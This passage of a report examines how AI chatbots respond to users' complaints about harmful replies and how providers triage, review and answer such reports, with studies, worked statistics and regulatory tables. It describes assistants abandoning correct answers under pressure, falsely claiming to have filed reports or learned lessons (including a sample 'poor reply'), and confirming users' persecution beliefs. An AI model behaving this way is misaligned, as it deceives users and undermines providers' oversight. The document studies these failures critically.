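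The researchers then trained BST 2.7B further on a mixture of the new dialogues and ordinary conversation. It apologised more often, about 90 per cent of the time. Raters judged the retrained model's replies more likely than the original's to lead to a civil conversation, by 83 per cent to 17, and found the retrained model no less engaging.

The retrained model answered complaints politely but did not reliably judge when an apology was appropriate. Five stock replies made up 85 per cent of its answers to complaints. When a user exclaimed "Oh that's so sexist!" about women's exclusion from voting, the model apologised as if it had been responsible. Ung and colleagues attribute such mistakes to models' general difficulty in working out what a remark referred to. The training data probably contributed, since every reply to a complaint in it accepted the criticism.

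Newer models rarely attack the user, but their politeness is a poor guide to whether they have changed their position. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in 2,310 scripted scenarios that asked a question and then challenged the answer. Some of the challenges were harm complaints, such as "That advice could cause real harm." Across all types of challenge, 85 per cent of replies validated the user, for instance with praise or an apology, while 65 per cent kept the original claim. A third of replies contained an explicit apology, and 59 per cent of those replies left the claim unchanged. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8 per cent of cases and a small DeepSeek model in 40 per cent.

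The study describes what models do but doesn't assess whether they should have held firm. Apologizing without changing the claim is right when the claim was true but hurtfully worded. If the assistant gave a dangerous dose, apologizing and repeating it more politely is useless.

*TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested how models respond when the user is wrong. It gave them correct solutions to problems in statics, the study of forces on structures at rest, together with a student's claim that the work was incorrect. GPT-6 Astra confirmed the correct work in 96.5 per cent of cases and Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5 per cent. But across all the proprietary models, 12.4 per cent of replies rejected a correct solution to a problem that the same model had solved on its own. The figure ranged from 1.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 25.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Statics has definite answers, so these results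 may not carry over to a complaint about a cruel remark, but they show that some recent models still give way to users who are wrong.

Many harm complaints say that a reply was bad without saying what would have been right. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges with no content can make models abandon correct answers but don't lead them to correct wrong ones. When a user complains, the assistant should therefore check its reply, against a reliable source if it can search for one, before deciding whether to change anything. Developers also need to test the answer the user sees, not just the reasoning, because *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) found that when strong reasoning models give in to a challenge, most often their written reasoning stays correct while the final answer switches to a wrong one.

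The assistant should acknowledge a user's concern without endorsing an unsupported claim. *FIGS* (2026) criticises earlier tests of sycophancy for not separating the two. A test that penalises all sympathetic language would push developers towards a colder assistant. Users know better than anyone whether a reply hurt them, so the assistant has no reason to dispute it, but their hurt does not settle whether a medicine is safe or what happened in 1987. The assistant should therefore rely on the user's account when deciding whether to apologise and drop a subject, and on evidence when deciding what to say is true. This is hard to achieve because training on people's approval rewards agreement.

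### Correcting the reply

An apology alone leaves the user with the same bad reply. Hong and colleagues gave 26 models 500 real complaints and sorted the responses by approach. Apologies made up 46 per cent, agreement with the user 29 per cent and immediate fixes only 3.6 per cent. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, responded satisfactorily to just 12.8 per cent of complaints.

These scores should be treated with caution because they came from a reward model that Hong and colleagues had trained to predict likes and dislikes, so a flattering response might score well. The researchers had also removed conversations with sexual, violent or otherwise harmful content, so most of the complaints were about ordinary failures such as long-windedness. Still, someone who complains about a harmful answer plausibly also wants a better one.

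Apologies that fix nothing may make matters worse. In the 2023 conversations, hostile messages followed 3.16 per cent of the assistant's apologies and 1.66 per cent of its other replies. The difference shrank but did not disappear when Zeng and colleagues allowed for refusals, conversation length and earlier hostility. Apologies and anger may both be common in conversations that are already going badly, so the study doesn't prove that one causes the other. In a sample that Zeng and colleagues checked, more than half of the genuine apologies only deflected the complaint. The researchers advise developers to improve the answer instead of apologising again.

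How quickly the assistant should correct itself depends on the harm. If it has recommended a dangerous dose, it should give the safe advice at once, because the user may be about to act on the wrong figure. If it has written something distressing, it should offer a new version and let the user decline.

The assistant should ask a clarifying question only when it can't tell what was wrong. DeepSeek V3 relied on clarifying questions more than any other model in the *UXBench* test and tied for the lowest score, though one weak model's result doesn't show that questions cause failure. A distressed user should not have to explain the harm before getting any help, so the assistant should give whatever help it can in the same reply as the question. The question should also be specific, because "Was it the joke about your weight?" is easier to answer than "Can you tell me more about how that made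 you feel?"

The assistant may continue a harmful line even after promising to stop, because the model's input for each new reply includes the earlier conversation. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) examined conversations in which a user had pressed a false claim on a model. Retracting the claim or telling the model to start afresh often failed while the old messages remained in the input. Removing, shortening or summarising those messages worked much more reliably. A harmful reply differs from a false claim, but the same remedy is worth trying. The software can replace the flagged reply in the model's input with a short note that the user found it harmful, and leave the original on the user's screen so that they can still report it.

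### The work that users do themselves

When an assistant does not correct itself, some users spend hours trying to correct it. In *User-Driven Value Alignment*, Fan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) studied people who had tried to stop AI companions, such as characters on Character.AI and Replika, from making discriminatory remarks. They collected 77 complaints from seven social media platforms, including 48 about misogyny and 30 about bias against LGBTQ+ people. They also interviewed 20 experienced users from six countries for one to two hours each. During the interviews, participants returned to a companion that had offended them and tried to correct it while thinking aloud.

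The researchers identified seven strategies in three groups. The technical strategies were deleting, regenerating or rewriting the offending message, and giving it a low rating. Some users argued with the companion by reasoning with it like a teacher, persuading it gently or getting angry. Others changed the character's settings or stepped outside the role-play with an "OOC" (out of character) note.

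Eleven of the 20 participants had tried reasoning with their companions, and the group generally thought patient teaching had the longest-lasting effect. Out-of-character (OOC) notes often produced a quick apology, but the prejudice could return. Deleting messages was emotionally hard. One woman compared it to making a boyfriend forget months of memories because of something he had said in anger. Another participant argued with a companion for several hours without success and was left "mentally and physically exhausted". A third described repeatedly deleting messages and seeing the problem return, which might one day make them give up on the companion.

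These experiences come from committed users who spent at least five hours a week with companions and had already tried to correct one. They can show what the effort involves but not how many people make it, and Fan and colleagues measured only how well the strategies seemed to work in the short term. Fan and colleagues also warn that relying on users to correct bias could let companies avoid responsibility. An assistant that responds properly to the first complaint would spare people much of this work. It should also respond to calm objections as readily as to angry ones, because users will learn to escalate if only escalation gets a correction.

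### Promises the assistant cannot keep

One participant in the study by Fan and colleagues found that talking gently to a character made it less likely to say discriminatory things, but it still said them when messaged from a new account. The character had adapted to the earlier messages in one conversation, and the model behind it had probably not changed.

*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested six AI systems by asking them to write messages justifying digital abuse, such as tracking a partner without consent. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote 142 of the 1,600 messages requested and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 54. When the researchers replied that a message was harmful, the systems acknowledged it every time. The researchers then repeated the successful requests in new conversations on the same day, and ChatGPT complied again with 137 of the 142 and Claude with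 52 of the 54. A week later, ChatGPT complied with 140 and Claude with all 54.

An assistant that says "I've learned from this" when a user reports a harmful reply is making a false statement. BST 2.7B had the same fault after its extra training. One of its stock replies promised to "reflect on that", but Ung and colleagues acknowledge that the model would keep making the same mistakes. An assistant can honestly say, "I'll avoid that for the rest of this conversation." If the product's memory feature has saved an instruction, the assistant can also say what was saved.

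If the assistant falsely claims to have filed a report, the provider can lose the report, because a user who believes the company already knows has no reason to press the button. The user may also wait for action that nobody is going to take. The assistant can offer to open the report form, but the user should see the transcript and press "Send report" themselves. The software, not the model, should confirm the report once the provider's server has received it. Providers can check for false claims by searching conversations for phrases such as "I've reported this" and comparing them with the record of reports received.

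### When someone is in danger

If a user has taken an overdose on the assistant's advice, the assistant should put the emergency number at the top of its reply and correct the advice in a sentence. It should wait until later to offer a report, because a report won't help the user in the emergency. If a user says that a reply has made them want to die, the assistant should ask directly whether they are in danger now, give a crisis line for their country and encourage them to contact someone they trust. The question about danger can be the only one in the reply.

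If the assistant refers a user to a doctor after every objection, the user may not notice when a referral is urgent. In the study by Alnasser and colleagues, 57 per cent of replies to challenges about health advice deferred to someone else, often by recommending a doctor. In an emergency, the assistant should say what the danger is, whom to contact and how soon.

### One complaint, two replies

Suppose the ChatGPT user with cancer had asked what to eat during chemotherapy, and the assistant had first said that a better diet and more exercise might have prevented the illness. The user writes: "People keep telling me this. It hurts to hear that I did this to myself."

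A poor reply might read: "You're absolutely right, and I sincerely apologise for any distress. Diet and exercise have nothing to do with cancer. I have reported this to our safety team and learned from it, so it won't happen again. Could you tell me which words upset you, why they did, and how you would like me to discuss your illness?"

A better reply would be: "I'm sorry. I suggested that you could have prevented your cancer, and I had no grounds for that. Habits affect the risk of some cancers across large groups of people, but nobody can tell from your habits why you became ill. If you feel sick during chemotherapy, small meals every few hours are often easier than three large ones, and cold food smells less. Your cancer team can adapt this to your treatment. If you'd like the company to review what I wrote, 'Report harm' opens a form, and nothing is sent until you submit it."

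The poor reply's apology for "any distress" leaves open whether the assistant did anything wrong. The better reply names the fault. The poor reply also retracts a fact that the user had not disputed. Diet and exercise do affect the risk of some cancers, and a patient who later learns this may feel both deceived and blamed. The better reply keeps the fact but withdraws the unfounded conclusion about this person.

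The poor reply also invents a report and a lesson learned. It asks three questions that make the user go over the hurt again, although they have already explained it, so the better reply asks none. Finally, the poor reply never returns to chemotherapy, so the user would have to ask for advice about food again from an assistant that had just insulted them.

The user might answer, "Just say that diet makes no difference." The assistant should not say this, but it doesn't need to repeat the statistics either. It can say that the illness is not the user's fault, promise not to raise the subject again in this conversation, and offer to suggest meals for the days after treatment.

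## Reviewing reports and answering the people who sent them

Once a user presses "Send report", the provider has to decide how soon someone reads the report, what to change because of it and what to tell the user. Social media companies have long made similar decisions about flagged posts. Chats are harder to review because the reviewer has to read the user's private conversation, though it helps that the provider usually has a record of exactly what its model wrote.

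### Which reports to read first

Reviewers should first handle reports where someone could get hurt while the report waits. Priority depends on how severe the harm is and whether anyone can still prevent or reverse it. For example, a report about a dangerous dose is urgent because the user may take it tonight, but a two-day delay will not make an assistant's insult from yesterday worse. The waiting times below are only examples.

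| Queue | Typical report | First look |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | A reply encouraged suicide, gave a dangerous dose or sexualised a child | Within an hour, day and night |
| Same day | A reply revealed somebody's home address | Within 24 hours |
| Ordinary | A reply blamed a patient for having cancer, or changed a surname to one from another caste | Within a week |
| Grouped | A reply was too long, or said the French Open was a golf tournament | No individual reading unless a pattern appears |

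Singha can restore his surname in seconds, so reviewers can take a few days to get to his report. They should not take months, because other people may be sending applications without noticing that the assistant has changed their names.

The category the user ticked is useful, but it should not alone decide which review queue the report goes to. Someone who ticks "False or misleading" may be reporting a false statement about how many tablets are safe to take. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* notes that reviewers sometimes find a violation in a different category from the one the user chose, and then act on the category they found.

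Suppose a provider receives 10,000 reports a day and each reviewer can handle 80, or one every six minutes in an eight-hour day. Reading every report takes 125 reviewers a day, so the provider has to employ just over 200 if each works 220 days a year. If 2 per cent of the reports are severe, three reviewers a day can handle those 200 reports. At a more realistic 20 minutes for each severe report, the provider needs nine a day.

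But someone first has to find the 200 severe reports. A triage classifier is a model that scores each report for severity. If it catches 90 per cent of the severe ones, it sends 180 a day to the fast queue and leaves 20 in the slow one. If the slow queue takes five days, about 100 severe reports are waiting in it at any time. The classifier will also flag some ordinary reports by mistake. If it flags 5 per cent of the 9,800, the fast queue grows to 670 a day.

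The provider could lower the threshold so that the classifier catches 98 per cent of severe reports, leaving only four a day in the slow queue. If false alarms then rose to 20 per cent, the fast queue would hold 2,156 reports and occupy 27 reviewers. A provider with 125 reviewers loses little, because its reviewers read every report the same day anyway and the classifier changes only the order. A provider with 60 reviewers leaves 5,200 reports a day unread. It has more reason to lower the threshold, since a severe report in its slow queue may never be read, but it would then read fewer ordinary complaints.

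Reviewers can find what the classifier misses only by reading a random sample of the slow queue. In the example with a 90 per cent catch rate, about one report in 470 in that queue is severe, so a sample of 500 will typically contain one. A team needs weeks of samples to measure how well its triage works. Users who write again because their situation has got worse give an earlier warning.

### Grouping reports and recreating the reply

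Many reports will be about the same fault, though the reported replies rarely contain the same words. Software can group reports with similar meanings, and a reviewer can then read a few from each group and write down what they have in common.

Bad grouping can hide a harm. If the software groups Singha's report with 200 complaints about misspelt names and the reviewer reads five reports from the group, the chance that his is among them is about one in 40. The provider will probably conclude that the assistant is careless with spelling. Each group should therefore keep all the original reports, because one of them may explain the rest and every sender still needs an answer. The provider should count people as well as reports, since one person or an organised campaign can send many.

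Reviewers often try to make the model produce the reported reply again. They don't need to do this to confirm that the reply happened if it is in the provider's log, but rerunning the stored conversation lets them measure how often the fault occurs and, later, check whether a fix has worked. They should use the same model version, hidden instructions and saved memories.

One clean rerun is very weak evidence that the model doesn't have the reported fault. If the fault appears in 2 per cent of replies to a prompt, the chance of seeing none in n reruns is 0.98ⁿ, which is 36 per cent for 50 reruns and about 5 per cent for 150. As a rule of thumb, after n clean reruns the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence, so 300 clean reruns can't rule out a fault that affects one reply in 100. For Singha's report, varying the surname and email address would also show which names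 the model changes and what it changes them to.

Sometimes the provider has no log, for example because the user chose a mode that keeps no history. The reviewer may then have only the user's copy and should mark the report as unconfirmed rather than false.

### What the reviewer needs to see

The reviewer needs to see the flagged reply, its context, the user's account of the harm, and anything else in the model's input, such as saved memories, documents or search results. OpenAI acknowledges that a worrying pattern can also run across several conversations, so the reviewer may need weeks of messages to assess a harm that builds up slowly.

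Most reports need much less, so the provider can limit exposure by opening the conversation in stages. The first screen might show the flagged reply, the six messages before it and the user's account. To see more of what the user agreed to send, the reviewer would select a reason, and the system would record who opened what. If the user has removed messages that seem essential, the reviewer should ask for them if the user has agreed to be contacted. The reviewer should not retrieve them from the log.

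Software can also hide names and contact details, but in Singha's case that would hide the evidence. Reviewers therefore need a way to reveal a hidden detail, again recording their reason. They seldom need to know whose account it is. A separate system can deliver the reply to the user, so that the reviewer who reads about someone's suicidal thoughts does not also see their name.

### Choosing a remedy

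The quickest remedy is a block, which stops the assistant from using one particular thing, such as an unreliable website or a character that another user created. OpenAI says its Model Quality team may apply filters after a report so that ChatGPT does not rely on an unreliable source again. A block is easy to reverse, but blocking a sentence achieves little because the model can rephrase it.

A change to a safety classifier, a model that checks messages or replies for harmful content, can catch the reworded versions, but its mistakes affect many more people. On a service that produces 100 million replies a day, a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of harmless replies blocks about 100,000 a day. The provider should test the change on earlier reports and on ordinary conversations that resemble them, such as a nurse's questions about overdoses.

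The provider needs to change its policy when the assistant followed the rules but the rules were wrong or incomplete. Perhaps the health policy required accuracy but didn't cover speculation about why a particular patient became ill. The reply to the cancer patient would then have complied with the policy, and a reviewer who could only apply existing rules would have closed the report. Reviewers need a way to send such cases to the people who write the policy.

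The reviewer should take no action when the reply was accurate and reasonable, even if the user disliked it, but should still record the reason. If the provider closes 50 reports about the same kind of reply for the same reason, someone more senior should review that reason.

Published lists of remedies still borrow heavily from social media. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI lists closing accounts, disabling links to shared conversations, blocking search results, and restricting user-made GPTs. Of these, only blocking search results would change what ChatGPT tells the next person.

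Acting against accounts also puts the people who report at risk. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, records that Character.AI and CHAI removed images when users reported them as child abuse, self-harm or pornography, and banned "the relevant account". On social media that account belongs to somebody else, but in a private chat it could belong to the person who sent the report, whose own messages about self-harm are part of the evidence. Providers should promise not to punish people for what they disclose in a harm report, and should publish any exceptions, such as child abuse material.

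### What people who flag want to know

The best evidence about what people expect after flagging comes from social media. *Cleaning Up the Streets* reports interviews, each lasting 30 to 90 minutes, with 25 people who had flagged a post within the past month. The researchers prioritised people from marginalised groups, who tend to see more abuse, and chose applicants who had written thoughtful answers. The interviews can therefore show what committed flaggers think, but not how common their views are.

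Most participants flagged content because they thought it was wrong and wanted to protect others from it. Few consulted the platform's rules. More than half thought every user had a duty to flag, and two compared it to cleaning up a shared space. Some flagged because a friend asked, and one said he might do so without looking at the post.

Participants had different ideas about what happened after they flagged a post. A few were confident that software made all the decisions. Others believed that staff investigated each flag, or only checked the software's decisions. When a post disappeared from their feed, three participants assumed that the platform had removed it, although nobody had told them so. One participant "liked" offensive posts, hoping they would spread, attract more flags and be reviewed faster.

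Participants wanted something like parcel tracking, with a confirmation, the current stage of the review and the final decision. One also wanted to know where software made decisions and where people did. Silence and broken promises discouraged people from reporting. One participant was selective about which posts to flag because platforms so often ignored flags. Another didn't flag a post that accused a sexual assault victim of lying, because she expected Twitter to treat it as an opinion.

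People who report replies in private chats probably also want an answer and are discouraged when none comes. Silence may discourage them more than it discourages people who flag posts, who can at least check whether the post is still there, because chat users can't see whether the model has changed. They are probably also confused about who reviews their reports, as the participants were about flags, since a chatbot that apologises may seem to have handled the report itself.

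Wanting to keep a shared space clean may be a weaker motive for reporting in a chat that nobody else can see, although a user may still want to spare the next person. Friends can't easily add their own reports, either. Participants thought that several flags on a post should speed up its review, and some wanted to make flags public, but neither idea suits a reply that only one person reads. Some also worried that the author of a flagged post would retaliate. An assistant's reply has no author to fear, though a character on a companion app may have a creator who would be angry.

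Privacy probably matters more when people report a chat than when they flag a stranger's post, because the chat report may contain far more of their personal information. One participant, worried about her personal information, feared that someone with bad intentions could get an entry-level job as a moderator.

Five participants thought platforms should review reports of some kinds of harm first, and seven thought platforms should treat all flags equally (the study lists one person in both groups). A provider that reviews reports about suicide before reports about insults should explain why, or people with less urgent complaints may think it has ignored them.

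### Replying, and hearing an appeal

Providers often fail to answer. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported 20 ChatGPT replies about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders through OpenAI's web form. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, only one answer arrived within two weeks. It came after seven days and did not identify the report it concerned.

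OpenAI may have reviewed the other 19, or grouped all 20 and answered once, but the girl could not have known which. The test involved a single account and two conversations, so it can't establish how often OpenAI answers, but it shows why a reply should identify the report it answers. Social media companies have similar trouble. The consultancy KPMG compared audits under the EU's Digital Services Act for 2024/2025 and found that in 43 per cent of them, the auditors gave a negative opinion on whether the service told people its decision in time and explained how to challenge it.

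A reply to Singha could read: "On 3 May you reported that the assistant had changed your surname. A reviewer read the messages you sent and agrees that it should not have done this. We have found the same fault in other conversations and are testing a fix. Until we finish, please check names in anything the assistant edits. You have until 3 November to add information or ask a different reviewer to look again."

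This message tells him who reviewed his report, what they concluded and what has not yet changed, without promising that the fault will never return. If the provider had taken no action, it would need to explain why in a sentence or two. The message should appear in his list of reports, and any notification should say only that there is an update, because someone else might read it on his phone.

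Users also need a way to appeal when they think the reviewer misunderstood. A reviewer who had never heard of caste surnames might close Singha's report as a spelling mistake, and an appeal would let him explain what "Sharma" conveys. A different reviewer should hear the appeal and read the new explanation before the first reviewer's notes.

If reviewers reverse a large share of appealed decisions, the first reviews are probably poor. A low share, or a small number of appeals, is only weak evidence that the first reviews are good, because people who expect to be ignored don't appeal. The provider can better estimate how often first reviews are wrong by having a second reviewer judge a random sample of closed reports without seeing the first decision.

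### Which rules require a channel

The most direct rule on reporting channels is Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy, which applies to apps on Google Play that generate content with AI, whatever country the developer is in. The table gives the main rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who is bound | What the channel must do |
|---|---|---|
| Google Play policy | Developers of apps that generate content with AI, including chatbots. Google exempts apps that only summarise or only host such content, and productivity apps that use AI to improve an existing feature. | Let users report offensive content without leaving the app. Developers should use the reports to improve filtering and moderation. |
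| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 16 and 20 | Article 16 binds hosting services, which store information that users provide. Article 20 binds online platforms, except small ones. | Article 16: accept electronic notices of illegal content from anyone, confirm receipt, and send the decision with the options for challenging it. Article 20: hear complaints free of charge for at least six months, with qualified staff supervising the decisions. |
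| UK Online Safety Act 2023 | Services where users can encounter one another's content, and search services, if they have links to the UK | Make it easy to report illegal content and, where children are likely to use the service, content harmful to them. Run an accessible complaints procedure. |
| China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, Article 15 | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | Offer a convenient way to complain, publish the procedure and the time limits for answering, and tell people the outcome. |
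| California's SB 243 and New York's companion law | Operators of companion chatbots | Neither law requires a channel for users to report replies. Both require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. |

Google's policy requires developers to provide a report button but not to answer reports. The European duties go much further on answering reports and handling appeals, but they were written for content that people upload, and lawyers disagree about how they apply to chatbots. A model's reply may not count as information that a user provided. Article 16 also covers only illegal content, so it would exclude the remark to the cancer patient and many other harms that users describe.

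On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued for this in February, because classification should depend on what a service does, even if it writes an answer instead of listing links. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports about 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to 30 September 2026. PPC Land (2026) says the deadline for complying with the stricter rules is the end of December, while the law firm Slaughter and May says January 2027.

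The classification leaves unclear whether Article 16 covers an ordinary private reply, because a search engine is not automatically a hosting service. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many of the questions raised by the classification to be answered only as the Commission supervises the service. In practice, OpenAI offers an Article 16 form and includes ChatGPT itself in its transparency report.

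The UK law has a similar gap. Ofcom, the regulator, says a chatbot falls outside the Act if it lets users talk only to the chatbot itself, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots, so providers with UK users should check the current law.

China's additional rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interaction took effect on 15 July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post. *Counter AI chatbot abuse by mandating user feedback channels, transparency* (Koh, 2026) described an earlier draft that would have required a human to take over any conversation about suicide or self-harm and notify a guardian or emergency contact, whether or not the user reported anything. The 2023 duty to handle complaints also covers these services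 if they generate content for the public.

From July 2027, California will require operators to report annually how often they refer users to crisis services. That number comes from the operator's own detection and won't cover harms that users reported. There is no US federal substitute. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to children or guard against them.

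Koh reports that in March 2026 experts in Singapore called for their government to mandate channels through which users could flag harmful replies, and for annual reports on how chatbots handle subjects such as self-harm. Zhang Renwen of Nanyang Technological University said the channels could work much as they do on social media and would help companies respond quickly. Experience with flagging on social media suggests that such a law should also require companies to answer the users who send reports.

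### What providers publish

Little public data exists on how many reports chatbot users send. The most detailed figures come from eSafety, which used its legal powers to question four companion services about the period from July to September 2025. The table shows how many user reports worldwide each company confirmed as breaches of its own terms.

| Service | Pornography | Child sexual exploitation and abuse | Self-harm | Trust and safety staff |
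|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 3,164 | 1,527 | 642 | 37 |
| CHAI | 504 | 8 | 28 | 6.5 |
| Chub AI | Not in its terms | 47 | Not in its terms | 0 |
| Nomi | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

These numbers can't show which service is safest. Character.AI is the largest of the four and had stricter rules on sexual content than some of the others. Chub AI's terms did not mention pornography, so a report of pornography there could not count as a breach. All 47 of its reports were about drawings and came from trusted flaggers (organisations with recognised expertise).

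Character.AI confirmed about 58 reports a day, assuming it counted none twice, and 16 of its 37 safety staff were moderators. The count excludes reports that reviewers rejected or never reached, so the moderators' workload could have been much larger. If reviewers confirmed one report in ten, the moderators would have had about 580 a day to read. To judge capacity, a regulator needs the total received, the number still waiting and the longest waits, as well as the number confirmed.

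OpenAI publishes spreadsheets of data on EU notices, sorted by the category the user selected, even where the reviewer decided that another applied. The waiting times can also mislead, because OpenAI calculates the figure for a broad category as the median of its subcategory medians, without allowing for the number of reports in each. If 1,000 reports in one subcategory had a median of 40 hours and two reports in another had a median of two hours, the published figure would be 21 hours, although the median across all the reports would be close to 40.

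OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports that the company sent to the US child protection clearing house in the first half of 2026, but it does not show how many began with a user. The blog Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to publish a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027. A count of user reports, with the share that led to a change, would be a useful addition to that report.

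### Reports from outside researchers

Researchers who test models find flaws that a report button cannot capture, such as the difference between Gemini's descriptions of two entrepreneurs with different surnames. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate channel for researchers, modelled on how software companies receive reports of security holes. Researchers would fill in a standard form giving the system and version, a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. Providers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules, and a shared body would pass the report to other companies whose models might have the same flaw.

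Reports from researchers need a different queue. A researcher may send the results of 1,000 paired prompts and plan to publish them on a set date. A moderator can't assess those results in six minutes, so the provider needs staff who can rerun the test and discuss the method. They should file the results with any related user reports, so that whoever reads Singha's complaint about his surname can also see how often the model changes other people's surnames.

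## What a user's report proves and what it does not

When Singha sends his report, the provider learns that he objected to a reply. A reviewer can check whether the assistant changed his surname and whether it broke a rule by doing so. The provider still does not know how many other people's surnames the assistant has changed, because those people may not have noticed the change or bothered to report it.

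To collect ground-truth labels, engineers choose a set of replies and have reviewers answer the same yes-or-no question about each one, such as "Does this reply encourage self-harm?" Users who press a report button choose the replies themselves and have no common question in mind, so one may mean that the reply was dangerous and another that it was rude. Not pressing the button isn't the same as answering "no", because the user may have noticed a problem without reporting it or stopped reading halfway.

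A flag is good evidence that the user objected to the reply, although some flags are accidental and an occasional one is deliberately false. It is weaker evidence that the reply broke one of the provider's rules, and it is not direct evidence of how common the harm is.

### A million replies

Suppose an assistant writes 1,000,000 replies and 2,000 of them are harmful. Users flag 5 per cent of the harmful replies and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones.

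| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| Harmless | 998 | 997,002 | 998,000 |
| Total | 1,098 | 998,902 | 1,000,000 |

In this hypothetical example, only about 9 per cent of the flagged replies are harmful (100 of 1,098), and 1,900 harmful replies go unflagged. The rate of about one flag per 900 replies is plausible, as Hong and colleagues found roughly one press of the dislike button per 600 conversations.

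In general, let p be the share of replies that are harmful, s the share of harmful replies that users flag, and f the share of harmless replies that they flag. Then:

share of flagged replies that are harmful = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The users in the example are good judges, since they are fifty times as likely to flag a harmful reply as a harmless one. Even so, most of the replies they flag are harmless, because harmless replies outnumber harmful ones 499 to 1.

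Flagged replies are still well worth reading, because one in 11 is harmful, compared with one in 500 replies picked at random. But the provider learns almost nothing when nobody flags a reply, since this lowers the chance that the reply is harmful only from 0.200 per cent to 0.190 per cent.

The other 998 flags are not necessarily mistakes, because "harmless" here means that a careful reviewer applying the provider's policy would pass the reply. The cancer patient's flag could be among them if the hurtful reply complied with the policy. A provider should not treat the 9 per cent as a measure of how often its users are right.

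The total number of flags is also a poor guide to whether harm is increasing. If the number of harmful replies doubled to 4,000, the total would rise from 1,098 to 1,196, or 9 per cent. If the provider instead made the button easier to find, and people began to flag 0.15 per cent of harmless replies, the total would rise by 45 per cent with no change in harm.

### What 301 flags revealed

In *Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction*, Sharma, Rushton and colleagues (2024) tested a mental-health tool with 15,531 visitors to the Mental Health America website. Visitors typed a negative thought, such as "I'll never complete my PhD", and the language model GPT-3 suggested more balanced ways of looking at the situation. It offered three suggestions at first, each with its own "Flag inappropriate" button. Users flagged 301 of the 46,593 suggestions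 they saw, or 0.65 per cent.

When the researchers read the flagged suggestions, they found a few dozen that repeated users' harsh descriptions of themselves. For example, someone who had written "I'm a failure" got the suggestion "I may be a 'failure', but I'm still trying my best." The tool already filtered hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content, and used a list of 50 phrase patterns to catch references to suicide or self-harm. Neither safeguard would stop a suggestion like this one, so the flags helped the researchers find a fault that the filters missed.

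Sharma and colleagues could not tell from the flags alone what rule to adopt. Repeating part of what someone has said usually helps them feel understood, so the researchers concluded that the model needs to distinguish what it should repeat from what it shouldn't. An engineer who used the flags directly as labels could have trained the model to stop repeating anything.

None of the 301 flagged suggestions referred to suicide or self-harm, and the researchers take this as a sign that their filters probably worked. They may be right, but the absence of such flags is weak evidence. Suppose 20 such suggestions had slipped through and users had a 5 per cent chance of flagging each one. The chance that they flagged none would be 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. If they had a 30 per cent chance of flagging each one, it would be under 0.1 per cent. The argument therefore depends on how readily people flag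 this kind of content, and we can't tell that from the flags alone. Searching all 46,593 suggestions with a broader list of phrases would be a better test.

Among the tool's users, 38.2 per cent of those who flagged something dropped out, compared with 46.5 per cent of those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who complain evidently don't always leave. But someone who was upset by a suggestion and closed the page without flagging anything would count as a dropout who hadn't flagged, so these figures can't show how many people left because of a harm.

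### Harm that users like

Users praise some harmful conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million randomly sampled conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, rather than relying on user reports. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated how far each remaining conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

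About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In one group of these, Claude told users over dozens of messages that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services really were persecuting them, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The users kept asking for this confirmation. Conversations with the potential to distort received more thumbs-ups than average, so a provider that searched for harm among its thumbs-downs would have missed many of them. Some kinds in which harm had visibly followed received fewer thumbs-ups than average.

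The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had taken hold, such as a user acting on a false belief. They found these in 0.048 per cent of conversations (95 per cent confidence interval: 0.045 to 0.052) and consider this a lower bound. A person who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to the chat to say so.

That interval is narrow because the sample was huge, and it doesn't account for rating errors by the models. In tests, Claude Opus 4.5 came within one severity level of the human rating more than 95 per cent of the time. An error of one level can turn "moderate" into "severe", and for a category this rare, a few such errors could change the estimate considerably.

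### Groups that report at different rates

Differences in reporting rates also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose the million replies are split equally between the assistant's website and its phone app, with 1,000 harmful replies on each. On the website the report button is always visible, and people flag 8 per cent of harmful replies. In the app they have to press and hold the reply to find the button, and they flag 2 per cent. After reviewers discard the flags on harmless replies, 80 confirmed reports remain from the website and 20 from the app.

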